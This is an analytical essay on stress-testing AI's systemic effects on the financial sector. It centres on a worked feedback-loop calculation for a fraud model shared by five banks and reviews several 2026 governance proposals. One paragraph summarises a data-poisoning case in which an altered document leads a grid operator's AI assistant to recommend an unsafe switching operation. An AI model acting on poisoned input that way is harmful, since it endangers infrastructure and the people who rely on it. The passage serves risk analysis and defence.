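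AI could be the subject of the Bank of England's next system-wide stress test. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials had discussed turmoil caused by AI as one option, and another source who said the Bank had decided nothing. In April, Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. In November, the Bank warned that AI agents and shared technology suppliers were deepening the connections between financial firms. A system-wide stress test, which the Bank already knows how to run, would be a good way to find out which of those connections matter.

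### A worked evaluation of a shared fraud model

Suppose five banks, with ten million accounts between them, use the same fraud model. An evaluation based on the Bank's method would have five steps.

1. **Choose a failure and measure its rate.** The developer runs a faulty version of the model on old transactions whose outcomes are known. It wrongly freezes 2% of accounts, or 200,000. This is the direct harm, D.
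2. **List the dependent institutions.** Besides the five banks, these include payment companies that rely on the model's approvals, a benefits agency that pays into the accounts, and the contractors who answer the banks' phones.
3. **Collect their response rules.** The assessor asks each bank who can change the model's threshold, how far and how quickly, and what they did the last time fraud losses rose.
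4. **Add up the reactions and ask again.** The assessor tells each institution what the others would do, and asks whether it would change its plans.
5. **Report a range for g.** The range should come with the answers that most affect it.

In the first round of questions, the banks say that they would tighten the threshold if fraud losses rose. Losses would rise, because 200,000 angry customers would keep real victims from getting through. The banks run the stricter threshold on old transactions and find that it would wrongly freeze another 80,000 accounts. The gain is 80,000/200,000 = 0.4, and the total is

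2%/(1 − 0.4) = 3.3%

Before the second round, the assessor points out that frozen customers will start using accounts they hold at other banks. Suppose three-quarters of them do. To the shared model, sudden activity in a quiet account looks like theft, and it freezes 40% of these accounts as well. This adds 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 to the gain, so the total becomes

2%/(1 − 0.4 − 0.3) = 6.7%

No bank would have found the effect of switching by examining only its own customers. Studying the two loops separately and adding the results would give a total of 4.2%, since tightening alone adds 1.3 percentage points to the original 2% and switching alone adds 0.9. The true total is higher because customers frozen by the stricter threshold also switch banks, and customers frozen after switching also phone to complain, which leads to more tightening.

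The banks' answers will be uncertain, so the assessor should try a range of values:

| Case | Gain from tightening | Gain from switching | Total g | Accounts frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Low estimates | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.0% |
| Central estimates | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.7% |
| High estimates | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 20% |

Even a range as wide as 4% to 20% can help the banks choose a remedy. If they agreed not to tighten the threshold until their phone lines had recovered, the central total would fall to 2%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.9%. Halving the model's error rate would lower it only to 3.3%. The agreement would probably be much cheaper, though the banks would have to accept some extra theft while it lasted.

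The constant gain is a simplification here too. If nobody has a third account to switch to, the central total is 5.4% instead of 6.7%. If the institutions affect one another unequally, the assessor needs a table of gains, like the one for trading agents.

Questions about backups need special care, because that is where the fund managers went wrong over repo. The five banks might all plan to hire temporary staff from the same call-centre company. Each plan could be reasonable on its own, but the company might have enough people for only one bank, so the assessor also has to ask the company whether it could supply them all.

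An AI developer can't wait 17 months before every release, but it may not have to, because most of the gain depends on the institutions' staff and policies. A regulator could measure the gain once a year, while the developer measures D for each new model. A new model might still change the gain by flagging fewer of the customers who switch banks, so the developer would need to rerun that part of the test.

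### Other ways to find and measure a loop

Analysts can find loops with little effort, before anyone tries to measure them, by using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. They list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information they receive. For each action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out why somebody might make each of these mistakes.

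At the bank, the manager uses the figure for fraud losses to decide when to tighten the threshold. That figure rises when thieves are busier, but also when victims can't reach the bank. The manager could therefore tighten the threshold at the wrong time, even if no one is careless and no component breaks. An assessor using STPA would find this loop but would not get a value for g. STPA is most useful for deciding which response rules to ask about.

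In an agent-based simulation, each bank and customer is a separate piece of software with its own rules. An assessor could run the invented case thousands of times with different staffing levels to find the level at which the gain passes 1, which they couldn't do with two rounds of questions. But a simulation contains only the reactions somebody thought to program, so one without switching customers would keep giving a total of about 3.3%. Simulations are more useful after an exercise has supplied realistic rules. The Bank plans to combine the methods this way, building its own simulations from what it learned from firms while continuing to consult them.

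In a live failover drill, the bank switches the model off for an hour and sees whether its reviewers can take over, which tests what people do instead of what they say. The drill gives good evidence about the cost of an outage, and so about D. It gives weaker evidence about g, because an hour is probably too short for a queue to raise fraud losses and the staff know the outage will end. The bank also can't freeze the accounts of 200,000 real customers to see where they take their money. But if all five banks held a drill on the same day, they would soon learn whether they were relying on the same backup.

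Incident data show how real customers behave and panic, which none of the other methods can fully reproduce. As with power lines, though, assessors may not be able to tell a loop from a common cause in the records. They could reduce this problem by recording when each freeze, threshold change and account switch happens.

### Three proposals from 2026

Several researchers have proposed ways to assess AI beyond the single model, and their proposals would cover different parts of the problem.

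*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) compares AI regulation with bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis, when supervisors examined individual banks but missed the risks building up across all of them. Its proposed early-warning system borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the crisis. Testers would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to expert groups with prepared response plans. Riskier models would also need larger safety buffers, such as more independent testing, stricter isolation or slower deployment.

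One of the measures that sets the size of the buffer is

effective compute at risk = C × A × R

where C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Reach includes the share of downstream systems and users that the model could affect, so this measure does take some account of dependent institutions. But it takes no account of how they react. Two models with the same score could cause totals that differ tenfold if one model's users had a gain of 0 and the other's had a gain of 0.9. Dividing the score by 1 − g would correct this in principle, but nobody yet has the values of g to put in.

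The Bank's exercise also suggests a risk in Mehta's buffers. LDI funds that hurried to refill their buffers put pressure on corporate bonds. Mehta wants controls on AI to tighten automatically when capabilities advance quickly, which could affect several developers at once. For now the proposal covers only systems that developers use internally, so the public would hardly notice the tighter controls. If it later covered products, as Mehta suggests it could, banks and agencies might lose access to several models in the same week. An exercise with those customers would be a sensible test before the proposal is extended to products.

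In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) pose five research questions about AI in essential services such as power, water and health care. They ask what new abilities AI gives attackers and defenders, how attackers can get into AI systems, how failures spread between infrastructures, who is really in control when a system is compromised, and whether organisations can detect, respond to and recover from a failure. They argue that a poor response amplifies all the other risks.

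In their example, a grid operator uses an AI assistant that consults technical documents. An attacker alters one of the documents, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching operation. A tired operator accepts it, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems, while other software reuses the same false information. Labelling this a data-poisoning attack would be correct but wouldn't explain why the trouble spread.

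Thapa and colleagues focus mainly on attacks and do not estimate how large any loop is. But one of their criteria, the time between detecting a failure and containing it, would help calculate the total. Suppose each round of the loop in the invented case takes a day. With the central gain of 0.7, banks that stop the loop after three rounds (counting the original failure) freeze 2% + 1.4% + 1.0% = 4.4% of accounts instead of 6.7%. Banks can practise and time containment even if they can't agree on g.

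A failure can also damage an institution's means of correcting it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the important question is whether AI makes organisations worse at "*noticing and correcting* mistakes". Staff may trust a system more with each uneventful month, without evidence that it deserves more trust. A person may still have to approve each decision, but with too little time, evidence or authority to refuse.

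Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework rather than a measurement, but a bank could turn their question into a test by planting known errors among the cases that reviewers check, before it adopts a model and again a year later. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors at first and 60% later, the share they missed would have doubled from 20% to 40%, even if the model had not changed.

An assessor should test whether an institution catches errors, and also measure how long it takes to change a rule after first accepting that the rule has harmed someone. Australia's welfare office knew that it was losing cases over Robodebt and kept the rule anyway, so this measure would have been a more useful warning there than any measurement of the software's accuracy. It would also complement Mehta's system and Thapa and colleagues' questions, which both depend on somebody acting on a warning.

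### Objections to estimating the gain

Very large AI failures are rare, so nobody can estimate g by averaging over many of them. Assessors don't need to, because the exercise assumes that the failure, such as a bad update that freezes 2% of accounts, has already happened. They need to know what the bank does when fraud losses rise by a fifth, which may happen every year, and how many customers a stricter threshold affects, which the bank can calculate today.

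That reply works for small and medium failures, but it gets weaker as the failure grows, because the gain can rise when spare capacity runs out, as it did on Microsoft's email servers. An assessor can look for capacity limits by asking how many calls, cases or patches each institution can handle, then testing a failure just above that number. But some limits will stay hidden until a disaster reaches them. If the plausible range for g includes 1, there may be no useful upper estimate of the total, and refining the questionnaire may not provide one. The assessor can still recommend a circuit breaker or another firm limit on the loop, since that doesn't require knowing g exactly.

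People may also not do what they say they will. The LDI funds and some of the Spanish power plants didn't react as written rules implied. The Bank warns that bankers might be more reluctant to buy bonds in a real crisis than they said they would be. It reduced this problem by asking participants to explain any plan that differed from what they had done in earlier crises, and by comparing both sides of the same transaction.

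For AI, assessors can also read the settings in software directly, which is much better than asking a manager what they are. Drills can check some of people's decisions. But these methods can't establish how a chief executive will act in a crisis that has no precedent and is attracting press attention. For decisions like that, assessors can only try several plausible choices and report how much the total changes. If one person's choice moves g from 0.5 to 0.9, the institution should probably write a rule for that choice in advance.

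Firms may also refuse to take part, because their plans could expose weaknesses to competitors and help thieves learn when a bank relaxes its checks. The Bank's experience is encouraging. Dozens of firms took part in both exercises, and the Bank protected them by publishing combined figures and removing the scales from some charts so that nobody could identify a firm. But the Bank supervises many of these firms, and they are used to giving it sensitive information. An AI developer that sells to them has no such authority, so a regulator would have to run the exercise.

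This works for banks, but I know of no single regulator that could collect plans from banks, benefits agencies, power companies and phone contractors. Several authorities could cooperate, as the Bank did with the pensions and financial conduct regulators, though those regulators shared an interest in one financial system. This objection does not yet have an adequate reply where the loop crosses sectors or national borders.

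Publishing the results could cause harm. If people read that late sellers of an asset will find no buyers, they have a reason to sell early, and publishing the estimate of g would then increase g. The effect depends on how a sensible reader would respond. A fund that learns it can't count on extra repo will probably keep more cash, which makes the next crisis milder, but a depositor who learns that a bank might not survive a run will probably withdraw, which makes a run more likely.

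Assessors can therefore publish findings like the one about repo promptly, and give findings that might start a run to the institutions first, so they have time to fix the problem. The Bank had a natural opportunity to do this between its two rounds. Delay works poorly when the problem can't be fixed quickly, because depositors bear a risk they don't know about, and a leak could alarm them more than an announcement would have. Publication and secrecy are both dangerous in that case, and a regulator can't choose between them by estimating g more accurately.
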